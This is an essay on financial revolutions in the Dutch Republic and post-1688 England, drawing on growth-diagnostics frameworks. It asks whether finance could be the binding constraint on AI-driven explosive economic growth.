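# Financial revolutions and the funding of growth takeoffs, from the Dutch Republic to AI

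## Saving, investment and finance in a growth takeoff

A financial revolution is a fast change in the instruments and institutions through which savers fund governments and firms. Several came before or alongside an acceleration in economic growth. In the Dutch Republic of the early seventeenth century, investors could buy and resell shares in a trading company. After 1688, English governments began to borrow for long terms and to secure the interest on specific taxes. In the 1830s and 1840s, British railway companies raised capital by selling shares to the public. Economists and historians still disagree about whether finance caused the growth or followed it. The question also matters for AI, because some economists think AI could make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does today, which would require funding for an enormous amount of new capital.

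### From saving to a working plant

Suppose a firm plans a glassworks that will cost $100 million and take two years to build. The plant will earn nothing until it opens, then $12 million a year after wages, materials and upkeep. The firm does not have $100 million, so it needs money from people who have not spent all their income. Saving is the part of income that households, firms and governments do not consume. Investment is spending on new buildings and machines, here the halls and furnaces. Buying an old share from another investor is not investment in this sense, because it adds nothing to the stock of capital. The investment rate is gross investment in new capital as a share of a year's output, or GDP.

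Investment uses labour and materials as well as money, so bricklayers who work on a glassworks cannot build houses in the same months. A country can invest more than it saves only by borrowing the difference from abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do.

The firm can raise the money in two main ways. It can sell bonds, which promise fixed interest and repayment by a set date, or shares, which give the holder a part of any profit the firm makes. A firm whose capital consists of shares that investors can hold and sell is a joint-stock company. Lenders compare the firm's bonds with the safest alternative. If government bonds pay 4% and the glassworks has to pay 6%, the difference, called the spread, is two percentage points, or 200 basis points. Lenders ask for this extra interest because the firm may default and its bonds may be hard to sell.

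The interest rate matters more for a plant that takes longer to build. Suppose a firm borrows $100 million at the start of a two-year build and adds the interest to the debt until the plant opens. At 6%, it owes about $112 million on opening day and pays $6.7 million a year in interest, which leaves a good profit. At 10%, it owes $121 million and pays $12.1 million a year, slightly more than the plant brings in, so the plant is not worth building.

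### What finance does

Ten thousand households with $10,000 each could pay for the glassworks, but they would have to find the firm, judge it, agree on terms and watch its managers for years. Banks, funds and the markets for shares and bonds move money from savers to investors, which is called intermediation. In *Finance and Growth*, a survey of the theory and evidence, Levine (2004) divides this work into five functions: collecting information about possible projects, monitoring firms once they have the money, spreading risk, pooling savings, and making it easier to exchange goods and services.

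Pooling savings lets a firm build at an efficient size. Gathering information about firms and monitoring them is expensive, and a small shareholder has little reason to pay for it when others might. A bank can do it once for thousands of depositors. Spreading risk changes which projects get funded. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti that Levine describes, the projects with the highest returns are risky and require large minimum investments. A saver who cannot hold small stakes in many such projects would have to put too much into one, and so chooses something safe and less productive.

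Savers may also need their money back early. A glassworks that has spent an investor's money on furnaces cannot return it if the investor falls ill in the second year. A share market lets that investor sell to someone else while the firm keeps the capital. The economist John Hicks argued in 1969 that industry had to wait for a financial revolution. In his account, the goods that English factories made in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution relied on inventions that were already old, but eighteenth-century England had a new kind of capital market, where savers could commit large sums for a long time because they could sell quickly.

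Joan Robinson argued that growth drives finance, writing in 1952 that "where enterprise leads finance follows", while Merton Miller thought the contribution of financial markets to growth "too obvious for serious discussion". Levine leans towards a causal role for finance, with two cautions for any takeoff. First, studies of the sources of growth find that accumulating physical capital explains little of it over the long run, so finance must raise growth largely by directing money to better uses. Second, good finance can lower saving, because people who earn more on their savings, or face less risk of losing them, may save less.

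Eighteenth-century France had few banks, yet people borrowed and lent on a large scale through notaries, who knew which clients had money and which had property to pledge. In *Detecting the Function of Finance through History*, van Bochove, Colvin and Gelderblom (2021) review three decades of historical research on finance and conclude that households, businesses and governments largely succeeded in getting the finance they sought, by very different routes. If they are right, a country without a stock exchange may have had no shortage of funds. To show that an exchange relieved a shortage, one has to identify what borrowers could not do before it opened.

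### Four limits on investment

If the glassworks is never built, saying that the firm "could not get the money" could describe at least four different situations.

The whole economy may save too little. In that case, households consume nearly everything they earn, foreigners will not lend more, and every builder competes for the same small pool of savings.

Savings may also exist but fail to reach the firm. In *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two causes. A country may lack institutions that can assess and reduce risk, or intermediation itself may work poorly, for example because of a banking monopoly or because borrowers have too little capital of their own to back a loan. In both cases, money sits idle or goes to worse projects while a good one goes unfunded.

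Savers may also decline to invest even when they have the money and an easy way to get it to the firm. They may doubt that anyone will buy the glass, or they may expect a tax collector, a corrupt official or an imitator to take most of the gain even if it sells well.

Finally, the firm may have its $100 million but no electricity. A new power line takes years, and if every firm in the region is waiting for one, more money mostly raises the price of a place in the queue. A shortage of electricity could also hold back a whole country. *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?* (McCulloch and Zileviciute, 2017) examines that possibility and how far very high electricity prices reflect such a shortage.

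A compact way to see how these limits interact comes from Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, who wrote for governments that had to choose which reforms to make first. In their model, capital and consumption grow at the rate

σ × [r × (1 − τ) − ρ]

where r is the return on capital, τ is the share of it that taxes or expropriation take, ρ is the interest rate that investors face, and σ measures how readily people put off consumption for a reward. Scarce saving and weak channels both raise ρ. Fear of losing the proceeds raises τ. Missing inputs such as power or skilled workers lower r, and so does poor technology.

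If σ is 1, the return is 10%, the tax share is one fifth and the interest rate is 5%, capital grows by 3% a year. Growth falls to 0.6% if power shortages cut the return to 7%, or if the power stays on but the interest rate rises to 7.4%. Growth and investment are equally low in both cases, so you cannot tell from the quantity of investment alone which limit is slowing growth.

### When finance is the binding constraint

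The binding constraint is the limit whose slight loosening would speed growth most at a given moment. Economists call the gain from such a loosening the constraint's shadow price. The binding constraint need not be the largest distortion. Hausmann and colleagues give the example of a heavy tax on foreign borrowing in a country where firms have few projects worth funding. Abolishing that tax would barely raise growth.

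Market prices often hint at whether a shortage of finance is holding back investment, as Hausmann and colleagues show by comparing Brazil and El Salvador. Both countries invested little in the 1990s, about 21% of GDP in Brazil and 17% in El Salvador, and both grew slowly after reforms that should have helped. Bank credit to private borrowers was about the same share of the economy in each, but the cost of borrowing differed. In 1998 Brazil's foreign bonds carried a spread of 1,226 basis points, and its overnight interest rate was above 30% after inflation. The country already had foreign debts worth 460% of its yearly exports. Brazil grew when foreign lenders were more willing to lend and slowed when they became less willing.

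More saving would have helped Brazil, but El Salvador lacked profitable projects to invest in. It had an investment-grade credit rating and some of the lowest interest rates in Latin America. Its banks had more money than local firms wanted to borrow and were lending to companies in neighboring countries. The strongest evidence is that when remittances from emigrants rose dramatically, Salvadorans consumed almost all of the increase and investment hardly rose.

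Later work by Hausmann with Bailey Klinger and Rodrigo Wagner turned this reasoning into four signs, which Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, sets out. A constraint probably binds if

- its shadow price is high;
- changes in it produce large changes in growth;
- people go to trouble to get around it;
- those who depend on it least do best.

In a growth takeoff, interest rates are high on sound projects, and construction rises and falls with the supply of credit. Firms borrow in unusual and costly ways, and companies rich enough to fund investment from their own profits have an advantage.

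The clearest case of finance holding back investment would be a glassworks that has signed customers, furnaces on order and a power connection, but still goes unbuilt for lack of money or can borrow only at a sharply higher rate than a similar project paid before. The customers, equipment and power matter because they help rule out other explanations. If a lender asks 12% because the glass may not sell, the high rate reflects doubtful returns, not a shortage of finance. A rising interest rate is not enough evidence by itself, because rates go up in any boom in which many people want to build at once, and a firm that expects to earn 30% will pay 8% without slowing down.

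Drawing on more than ten years of diagnosing what constrains growth, Cheston and colleagues report that it is often harder to rule out finance as a constraint than to show that it is one. They also report that finance has often received more attention than it deserved.

Critics whom Lippolis cites object that the method assumes that more investment is the key to growth, although research by Hausmann and Rodrik themselves, with Lant Pritchett, suggests that higher investment does not predict when growth will accelerate. A more serious problem for analysing a takeoff is that the binding constraint changes. The Dominican Republic grew very fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002 exposed weak institutions that had mattered less when the economy was smaller. An analyst can identify the constraint that binds today, but Lippolis doubts that any method can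 predict which one will bind after several years of rapid growth, which is what one would like to know about AI.

### Takeoffs and explosive growth

A growth takeoff is a lasting rise in an economy's growth rate. The standard example is Britain's Industrial Revolution, though it was slow by today's measure. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) fits trend lines to yearly estimates of output from 1270 to 1913. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) puts world growth since 1900 at about 3% a year; before 1700, world output took centuries to double.

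| Economy and period | Measure | Growth per year | Time to double | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, before 1663 | Output per person | 0.03% | about 2,300 years | Crafts and Mills |
| England, 1663–1707 | Output per person | 0.84% | 83 years | Crafts and Mills |
| Britain, 1707–1822 | Output per person | 0.27% | 257 years | Crafts and Mills |
| Britain, 1822–1913 | Output per person | 1.03% | 68 years | Crafts and Mills |
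| Britain, at the 1857 peak | Total output | 2.27% | 31 years | Crafts and Mills |
| World, since 1900 | Total output | about 3% | 20–30 years | Davidson |
| Explosive growth | Total output | 30% | 2–3 years | Davidson |

In Britain, growth in output per person sped up around 1663, about 25 years before the political revolution of 1688 opened the way to new methods of government borrowing, and slowed again after 1707. This timing does not fit a simple sequence in which new finance comes first and growth follows. The exact years are uncertain, though, because Crafts and Mills chose the breaks by eye, starting from an earlier narrative of the same data. They then checked that nearby dates fitted no better.

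Explosive growth means growth in world output of more than 30% a year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also require output to exceed 130% of its previous annual peak, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count. The Industrial Revolution added about three quarters of a percentage point to Britain's annual growth per person, whereas explosive growth would add about 27 points to annual growth in total world output.

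Investment is a large part of the reason to think a growth takeoff from AI is possible. Davidson points out that a firm that keeps buying laptops today soon runs out of people to use them, so each further laptop adds less. If AI systems could do those people's work, labor would become a kind of capital that firms could buy, and an economy could expand its workforce as fast as it could pay for chips, buildings and power. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate in a simple model that saving about a fifth of output could be enough for 30% growth, if the computing equipment to replace one worker costs about $15,000. They also list capital, land and energy among the inputs that might not accumulate quickly enough.

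Something other than money may limit growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, stresses "weak links", the tasks that people must still do and that hold back everything around them. In his work with Christopher Tonetti, as summarized by the Princeton webinar series Markus' Academy, such tasks delay explosive growth by about 75 years. If so, cheaper finance would do little to make that growth arrive sooner. The question about AI is therefore whether capital markets could fund the investment that explosive growth would need, and whether a shortage of finance would slow that growth before a shortage of power, equipment, human labor or worthwhile projects did.

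Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. Archives show who bought the new securities in the Dutch Republic and Britain and what the money paid for, and estimates of past investment show how much capital industry needed. Statistical studies test whether finance affects growth across many countries and years. Growth models give the investment rates that explosive growth would require. Interest rates and share prices reflect what investors expect. The financing of AI data centers up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence on whether builders with customers and electric power can raise the money.

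## Archival evidence from the Dutch Republic

Holland was the richest province of the Dutch Republic, the state that the northern Netherlands formed during a revolt against Spain in the late sixteenth century. Its merchants, tax receivers and town secretaries left account books and registers from which historians can work out who lent money, to whom and at what interest rate. The Dutch economy grew fastest between about 1590 and 1650, and these records help show whether new kinds of finance came before that growth and what the money paid for.

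### Annuities and single voyages

In the sixteenth century the province of Holland borrowed mainly by selling annuities. A buyer paid a lump sum and received a yearly income, either for life or until the province chose to redeem the annuity by repaying the sum. Holland's cities acted as intermediaries between the province and its lenders. In 1482 the six largest took out a loan on its behalf, and local tax receivers later sold the annuities and paid the interest. Gelderblom and Jonker (2011), in *Public Finance and Economic Growth*, describe how lenders slowly came to trust this arrangement. In the 1540s only Amsterdam had willing buyers, and elsewhere officials made office holders and rich citizens buy. A decade later the province could sell annuities without compulsion. They still rarely changed hands. The registers of the town of Gouda list only two transfers of redeemable annuities in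 the 1550s.

The revolt ruined Holland's credit. The province suspended interest payments in 1572 and borrowed from army commanders and suppliers at very high rates. Its credit recovered in the 1590s, after the Spanish advance stalled and tax receipts began to rise, and the rate on new annuities fell from 12% in 1590 to 8.3% in 1597.

By then the province was competing with merchants for the same savings. Dutch ships first sailed for Asia in 1595. A group of merchants formed a partnership for each expedition and raised money for ships, crews and the silver to buy spices. When the ships came home, the partners sold the cargo, divided the proceeds and closed the accounts. Gaastra, in *The Amsterdam Capital Market and the Dutch East India Company*, counts 65 ships up to 1602, while Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2012), in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, count 80. Returns were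 usually so high that the organizers had little trouble getting investors to fund the next voyage.

European trade was booming too, and annuities looked like a poor investment by comparison. Between 1599 and 1603 Holland sold only 900,000 guilders of them to voluntary buyers. It raised another 3.2 million through forced loans, for which officials assessed the wealth of every household, and 2.4 million in short-term bills. Private business was crowding out government borrowing, the reverse of what economists usually worry about.

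### The East India Company

Rivalry between the cities' expeditions weakened the Dutch position in Asia. In 1602 the Republic's central assembly, the Estates General, merged them into the Dutch East India Company, or VOC, and gave it a monopoly for 21 years. The company had six branches, called chambers, in different ports. Anyone could subscribe, with no minimum (Euronews, 2025). Investors put up 6,440,200 guilders, of which 3,686,430 went to the Amsterdam chamber. According to Gaastra, Amsterdam's subscription list had 1,143 names, 84 of them listed for 10,000 guilders or more. For comparison, average wealth in Holland was about 300 guilders per person in 1600.

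The founders planned to return this money after ten years, when the company would wind up and shareholders could decide whether to join a successor. They called in the capital over four installments, the last in 1606, and planned to pay for later fleets by selling the cargoes of earlier ones.

Gelderblom and colleagues reconstructed the VOC's fleets, sales and debts to find out why this plan failed. The company fought Spain and Portugal as well as trading, so it built forts and kept ships and soldiers in Asia. By 1609 its wars cost more than 400,000 guilders a year. Meanwhile, merchants were still selling off spices from the earlier expeditions, which held down the company's sales. In 1608 and 1609 it could send out only three small ships.

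Cornelis Matelieff, an admiral of the Dutch East India Company (VOC), saw that the planned liquidation made the company's funding problems worse. Existing shareholders had no reason to pay for forts that would bring in nothing before 1612, and new investors would not join a successor to a company that had failed to secure its position. Matelieff advised the government to cancel the liquidation. Isaac Lemaire, a former director, protested that this would be illegal and unfair to shareholders.

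The directors tried to buy off the discontent. Between 1610 and 1612 they declared dividends of 162.5% of the capital, or 10.4 million guilders, equal to each shareholder's full stake plus ten years' interest at 6.25%. They did not have the cash, so they offered most of the dividends in spices, which most shareholders refused. In July 1612 the Estates General still allowed the company to ignore the liquidation, and some shareholders waited until 1616 for the last of their money. The VOC gained permanent capital, later a standard part of company law, because the government let the directors break the charter. In the published version of the study, Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2013) conclude that "legal form followed economic function", which fits Robinson's view that finance follows enterprise.

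There are several signs that finance was the VOC's binding constraint in these years. It offered buyers discounts for early payment that worked out at slightly more than 10% a year, when ordinary loans cost 7% or less. Its Enkhuizen chamber took no part in the 1607 fleet. In 1613 the directors persuaded a group made up almost entirely of shareholders to guarantee, for a 5% premium, at least 3.2 million guilders in revenue from one fleet.

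Yet Amsterdam had plenty of savings. The directors accepted the costly discounts partly because they were personally liable for ordinary loans and did not want to owe more. They could not easily sell new shares either, because they had just broken their promise to existing shareholders. The shortage came from the company's terms with its investors and from weak sales, as European demand for spices grew slowly. Borrowing became easier after 1617, when the chambers began to guarantee one another's debts. In 1623 the directors declared that they were no longer personally liable for the company's debts.

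### Share trading and the price of credit

Once the liquidation was dropped, a shareholder who wanted the capital back had to find a buyer. The charter allowed a chamber's bookkeeper to transfer shares from one name to another in its register. The first buyers were people who still wanted shares after the subscription had closed. Most of this early trading took place in Amsterdam. The Rotterdam chamber, which had raised far less capital, registered about four transfers a year.

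Owners could also pledge shares as security for a loan, which let them raise cash for a few months without selling. If they failed to repay, the lender could easily sell the shares. Gelderblom and Jonker found 67 such loans in the books of one Amsterdam banker between 1673 and 1683. The lowest rate was 3.5% in 1677 and 2.5% in 1683. Lenders also accepted government debt as security. In 1668 the merchant Louys Trip lent 20,000 guilders at 3.5% against bills with a face value of 22,600, a margin of about a tenth in case their price fell.

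Gelderblom and Jonker (2004) argue in *Completing a Financial Revolution* that the Amsterdam capital market grew out of VOC shares. The shares offered investors the prospect of speculative gains and access to their money when they needed it, and the booming trade in them led to new ways of borrowing. The evidence comes largely from private business, including interest rates on merchants' loans in Amsterdam and the ledgers of Hans Thijs, an investor whose accounts for 1604 to 1610 survive in Leiden. The table compares private interest rates with those the province paid. Its figures come from Gelderblom and Jonker's later study, except those for the VOC's borrowing in 1604 and 1605, which come from Gelderblom and colleagues.

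| Date | Province of Holland | Private borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 1590 | 12% | |
| 1597 | 8.3% | |
| 1604–1605 | 7% | 7% or less (VOC, Amsterdam chamber) |
| 1608 | 6.25% | close to 6.25% (merchants and VOC) |
| 1655 | 4%, cut from 5% | 4.5% |
| 1660 | 4% | 3–3.5% (leading merchants) |

Gelderblom and Jonker conclude that by 1609 the market in VOC shares was strong enough for investors to dictate the terms of new public debt. Investors in Amsterdam were trading these shares within a few years of 1602, but a liquid market in Holland's public debt appeared only some 70 years later. Accounts of financial revolutions usually reverse this order and start with the government. In the historian Peter Dickson's 1967 version, a state replaces haphazard short-term loans with long-term debt under parliamentary control. Savers come to see this debt as safe and easy to sell, its interest rate falls, and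 private business benefits afterwards.

The archives leave little doubt about that order, but they are less clear on how much VOC shares contributed to cheaper credit. The province's interest rate had already fallen by almost four percentage points before the company existed, and it fell by only about two more by 1608. Tax revenue doubled between 1590 and 1609, and the fortunes of Amsterdam merchants may have grown by as much as 12.5% a year. Regardless of share trading, then, lenders had more money to lend and the province had become a safer borrower.

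"Dictate" may also be too strong. A truce with Spain in 1609 gave Holland the chance to replace its bills and older annuities with new ones at 6.25%. In their 2011 study, Gelderblom and Jonker find that investors resented the lower rate and slowed the conversion. The province offered to repay those who refused, and most investors eventually accepted the new rate because they did not want their money back.

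### Where the lenders found the money

Holland's debt rose from 14.4 million guilders in 1609 to 125.5 million in 1648, when the war with Spain ended. Many economists explain such borrowing by trust in the government, since people lend when a parliament and secure taxes make repayment likely. Gelderblom and Jonker point out that lenders must also have money to spare. They reconstructed the province's debt year by year from the resolutions of its assembly and the records of its tax receivers, then looked for where the lenders' money came from.

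Much of the money lent to Holland was interest the province had paid on its existing debt. Between 1621 and 1648 the debt grew by roughly as much as the province paid out in interest, so lenders as a group could fund the whole increase by lending their interest back. They seldom had to add more than 1 million guilders a year. The arrangement depended on taxpayers, who could afford the interest because the economy was expanding. By one estimate, average wealth in Holland had reached 650 guilders a head by 1650, more than twice the 1600 level.

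By 1648 short-term bills made up about 60% of the debt. They ran for up to twelve months, but holders renewed them year after year. In 1621 holders asked for only 56,000 guilders back. Merchants liked bills because a tax receiver would redeem them at full value and because merchants could transfer them without paying the 3.3% duty on transfers of annuities. The market in public debt came so late partly because few people needed to sell a bill to another investor when they could take it to the tax receiver.

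In 1672, France, England and two German princes attacked the Republic. Bill holders rushed to get their money out, and in June the province of Holland stopped redeeming bills but kept paying interest. Holders who needed cash now had to sell to one another, and at the lowest point bills sold for 30% of face value. The crisis thus created the first active market in Holland's public debt, a market the provincial assembly had not wanted.

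Gelderblom and Jonker argue that abundant savings and a weakening economy brought interest rates down after 1650, without any improvement in property rights. Growth was slowing, and the province of Holland had stopped adding to its debt but still paid lenders around 6 million guilders a year more than it borrowed from them. Those lenders could not find enough good uses for the money at home. On this reading, Holland resembled El Salvador in the 1990s, where borrowing was cheap because good projects were scarce.

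### Cheap capital without early industry

Dutch savers increasingly lent abroad. From the late 1650s, the kings of Denmark and England, among others, sought loans in Holland. The essay *Age of Invention How the Dutch Did It Better* reports that Dutch interest rates were often 3–4% when the English still paid 6–8%. In the eighteenth century the VOC borrowed at 2.5–3%, and its shareholders earned about 2.9% a year on the market price of their shares. Gaastra reports that Dutch foreign investments were 350 million guilders in 1780, more than fifty times the VOC's starting capital, and 500 to 650 million in 1790.

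Some of this money went to the French state, which raised an unprecedented series of loans between 1781 and 1787 (Riley 1973, *Dutch Investment in France, 1781-1787*). Some went to the American revolutionaries. In the 1790s, as Rouwenhorst recounts, Dutch investors also paid for building lots in Washington and large tracts of western New York.

Britain industrialized first, and Belgium and Germany followed before the Netherlands did, even though the Dutch Republic had cheap capital and a sophisticated share market. Those advantages were therefore not enough to start a growth takeoff.

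Dutch investors more likely bought foreign securities because they saw too little to invest in at home than because they were timid, as critics at the time and since have claimed. Their American purchases included land in a capital city that hardly existed yet, which suggests they were willing to take large risks. English merchants of the seventeenth century often cited the lack of investment opportunities in the Republic to explain why Dutch interest rates were so low.

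Costs may explain why Dutch opportunities were limited. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the steam engine and the early spinning machines were profitable in Britain because labor there was expensive and coal was cheap. If Allen is right, a low interest rate could not have made the same machines profitable where coal cost much more. Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, rejects this kind of reasoning.

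Other explanations are political. *The Political Economy of the Dutch Republic*, a volume Gelderblom edited in 2009, describes how the Dutch seemed unable to adapt institutions that had once worked well, and how the wars of the late eighteenth century and the French invasion of 1795 followed. The public debt may also have done harm. By 1713 Holland owed almost 300 million guilders, more than fourteen years of tax revenue, and the taxes needed to pay the interest left investors with less of their earnings.

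All these explanations except investors' timidity concern how much a Dutch project could earn or how much of the gain its owner could keep. In the growth formula of Hausmann and colleagues, ρ was already low in Holland, so a further fall would have done little for growth if r was low or τ was high.

The Dutch records are strong evidence against the claim that cheap capital is sufficient for industrialization. They cannot show that it is unnecessary, or that it made no difference to seventeenth-century growth. To judge its effect on growth, we would need to know how Dutch trade would have developed without VOC shares. Trade and tax revenue were growing quickly before 1602, so shares did not start the boom, but they could have prolonged it.

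How they might have done so is hard to trace. The VOC raised new capital on the share market only once. After investors paid the last installment in 1606, trading moved shares between investors, and the company funded its expansion from profits and loans. Any wider benefit probably came from merchants who borrowed against their shares to fund other business. The best evidence on such loans comes from the ledgers of a few wealthy men, which contain little about what a brewer or a weaver paid for credit.

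Interest rates raise a similar problem. The historian Larry Epstein showed that borrowing rates fell for governments across Europe, including absolute monarchies. Gelderblom and Jonker attribute much of this fall to savers in rich centers such as Amsterdam, who lent elsewhere for higher returns. When a government reforms its finances and then borrows at a lower rate, its own records may not show how much of the fall came from the reform and how much from the supply of foreign savings.

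## Government borrowing in England after 1688

In November 1688 William of Orange, the military commander of the Dutch Republic, landed in England with an army, and King James II fled to France. Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary, James's daughter. Ten years after this Glorious Revolution, the English government owed many times what earlier kings had managed to borrow, and by the 1730s it was borrowing at 3%. England became the standard example of a political reform that made capital cheap, but the reform may be only part of the explanation, because interest rates had been falling across Europe for much of the century.

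### From forced loans to funded debt

English kings had a poor record with lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up he paid the interest but did not repay the principal, and then he paid nothing for several years. The lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II defaulted on more than £1 million, in what historians call the Stop of the Exchequer. By 1688 the government owed about £1 million, or 2–3% of a year's output. It could borrow only small amounts for short terms, at rates between 6% and 30%, while Holland borrowed long-term at 4%.

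The changes that Dickson named the financial revolution began in the 1690s, during a nine-year war with France. The government started to take out long-term loans, and with each loan Parliament passed a new tax to pay the interest. Debt backed by such a tax is called funded debt. The first large loan of this kind came in 1693. Several of the taxes raised less than the interest due, so in 1698 the government set up a separate fund to cover shortfalls.

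In 1694 William's government needed another £1.2 million. It offered subscribers 8% interest and the right to form a company, the Bank of England, which could issue banknotes up to the amount of the loan. The organizers expected slow sales, but investors took a third of the loan on the first day, another third over the next two days, and the rest within about ten more days. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. It also came to handle more and more of the government's incoming payments, so it could cut off the government if it stopped paying its creditors.

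The Bank made government debt easier to resell because subscribers who wanted cash could sell their Bank shares, much as VOC shareholders did in Amsterdam. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports that the Bank and two later companies, the New East India Company and the South Sea Company, held more than 90% of the funded debt until the late 1740s.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, compiled the figures in the table, taking the interest rates from Dickson's book.

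| Years | Government debt | Interest on selected long-term loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | no long-term loans |
| 1693–1695 | £8.4 million (1695) | 14% (1693); 14% and 8% (both March 1694) |
| 1697–1698 | £16.7 million (1697) | 6.3% (1697); 8% (1698) |
| 1707–1710 | £21.4 million (1710) | 6.25% (1707) |
| 1720–1721 | £54.0 million (1720) | 5% (1721) |
| 1728–1731 | £51.4 million (1730) | 4% (1728); 3% (1731) |
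| 1739–1740 | £47.4 million (1740) | 3% (1739) |

The early loans make the fall in interest look steeper than it was. In March 1694 the government borrowed £1 million at 14% and £1.2 million from the Bank's subscribers at 8%. The government's reputation cannot have changed that much within a month. The Bank's shareholders accepted less interest because they also got a valuable right to issue banknotes. The 14% loan of 1693 consisted of life annuities, whose payments included both interest and a return of the buyer's capital.

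### The argument from limits on the Crown to growth

North and Weingast connect these events to economic growth in five steps:

1. After 1688 the Crown could not raise taxes or change the terms of a loan without Parliament.
2. Parliament represented people with wealth, so the government's promise to repay became credible.
3. Lenders supplied far more money and accepted lower interest.
4. The banks and markets that grew up around government debt also served private borrowers, whose interest rates fell too.
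5. Cheaper capital made more projects worth funding, and the economy grew.

Kings had always had some reason to repay, since a king who defaulted would find it harder to borrow again. North and Weingast argue that this was too weak a check in wartime. A king who might lose his throne the next year had little to gain from a good reputation with lenders ten years later, so the temptation to default was strongest when the Crown most needed money. After 1688, the Crown could not default without the consent of Parliament, which had already removed two kings. Parliament itself could have acted against lenders, but the Crown, the Commons and the Lords all had to agree to any change in the law, and the Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will.

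North and Weingast's evidence is strongest on the government's own borrowing. The debt rose from 2–3% of annual output to about 40% in nine years, and to roughly 100% by 1720. A government that suddenly wants to borrow much more usually has to pay higher interest rates, but England's rates fell, so North and Weingast conclude that lenders must have thought the government a safer borrower. They have far less evidence on private credit, and write that "we cannot perform a major test of our thesis".

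### Parliament's control over new debt

Critics reply that few of the limits on the Crown were new. *1688 and all that* (Hodgson, 2016) collects their objections. Parliament had tried to oversee government finances in 1624, 1644 and 1677, and the property of wealthy English people had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century. The historian Anne Murphy argues that the new government's financial promises were no more credible than those of earlier kings, and that investors had to demand better protection.

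Cox defends 1688 as a turning point, but for different reasons. Earlier kings had received most of their taxes for life. Parliament granted William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for a year. Cox measures how much power this gave Parliament by the share of royal income that it could soon cut off. If a king has a permanent income P and a further income T that expires in n years, and discounts the future at a rate r, the share is

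T ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P + T)

William and Mary had revenue of about £2.9 million a year, of which about £0.7 million counts as permanent and the rest could end within a year unless renewed. At a discount rate of 10%, 69% of the present value of this revenue, if it continued indefinitely, depended on renewal, compared with 7% for James II.

William could borrow without Parliament's approval until 1693, when he gave up that power. The war had left the government desperate for money, and the customs grant was about to expire. Cox used the period's tax bills to measure how much borrowing Parliament had authorized. Between 1672 and 1688, authorized loans came to about 5% of the Crown's yearly income. They rose to 75% in the first three years of William and Mary's reign and were still 46% in 1699–1700, after the war had ended.

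Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about what protected lenders. In their account, it was Parliament's power to veto a default. Cox argues that a veto doesn't help when the tax behind a loan brings in too little, because the government then defaults unless the king and Parliament agree to a new tax. Lenders needed a borrower that could raise more taxes when necessary, which a king could do only with Parliament. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, and had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

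According to Cox, funded debt rose from zero before 1693 to £4.1 million in 1705 and £29.6 million in 1715. War explains why the government wanted this money, but not why people lent it. Charles II was also preparing for war in 1672, when he defaulted. There is a strong case for a sharp break after 1688 in how much the government could borrow and for how long.

### Interest rates after 1688

The evidence on the price of borrowing is much less favorable to North and Weingast. Any borrower's interest rate, i, has three parts:

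i = r + d + l

Here r is the interest rate on the safest debt, and the spread above it has two parts: d compensates lenders for the risk of default, and l for the difficulty of selling the debt. A government that lenders trust more should have a lower d. Historians often use the rate that the province of Holland paid as r, to separate it from d.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, studied the cost of British government debt from 1690 to 1790. The cost stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Glorious Revolution, partly because of wars and political instability, and moved with Holland's. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well, and its debt per person stayed below Holland's until about 1780. Their earlier working paper, *Constitutions and Commitment*, reports that the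 risk premium on British debt rose in the decades after 1688. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

Their measure may respond slowly because it divides the interest the government paid by all its outstanding debt, so expensive old loans keep it high after new loans have become cheaper. But the rates on new loans in the table follow a similar pattern. The government paid 6.25% in 1707, well above what Holland had paid decades earlier, and did not reach 4% until the 1720s. Much of the money that brought about this later fall came from abroad. Dutch savers played a major part in funding British deficits from the 1720s to the late 1770s.

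Cox replies that interest rates are a poor test of trust in a government. Charging a doubtful king more is risky, because a king who owes 30% interest has more to gain by defaulting than one who owes 6%. Lenders do better to lend him less and for a shorter time. Nobody willingly made long-term loans to the Crown before 1693, so there is no earlier long-term rate to compare with the later ones. This is a good reason to give more weight to how much the government borrowed than to the interest rate it paid.

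Cox also separates long-term from short-term loans in Sussman and Yafeh's figures. The cost of long-term debt fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699, and the cost of short-term loans fell from about 10% in the early 1690s to 7–9% between 1694 and 1700. These were quick improvements, but the war with France ended in 1697 with William still on the throne, and peace would have reassured lenders under almost any constitution.

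The political scientist Stasavage offers another explanation for why rates stayed high for so long. Most members of both houses of Parliament owned land, and the taxes that paid the interest on the debt fell partly on land, so members had a reason to default. Lenders were safe only when the Whigs, a party that allied landowners with London financiers, held enough power to block a default. The rival Tories disliked both the debt and the land tax. Between 1694 and 1715 the Bank of England had 30 Whig directors and 3 Tory ones.

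The Tories took over the cabinet in 1710 and won a landslide election that October. Shares in the Bank of England fell by 20% between July and early November, and the interest rate on new government loans rose. Britain had already been at war for eight years, so the outbreak of war does not explain these changes. In 1711 the new government made holders of overdue navy debts accept shares in the South Sea Company instead of money, which shows that partial default was still possible under a powerful Parliament.

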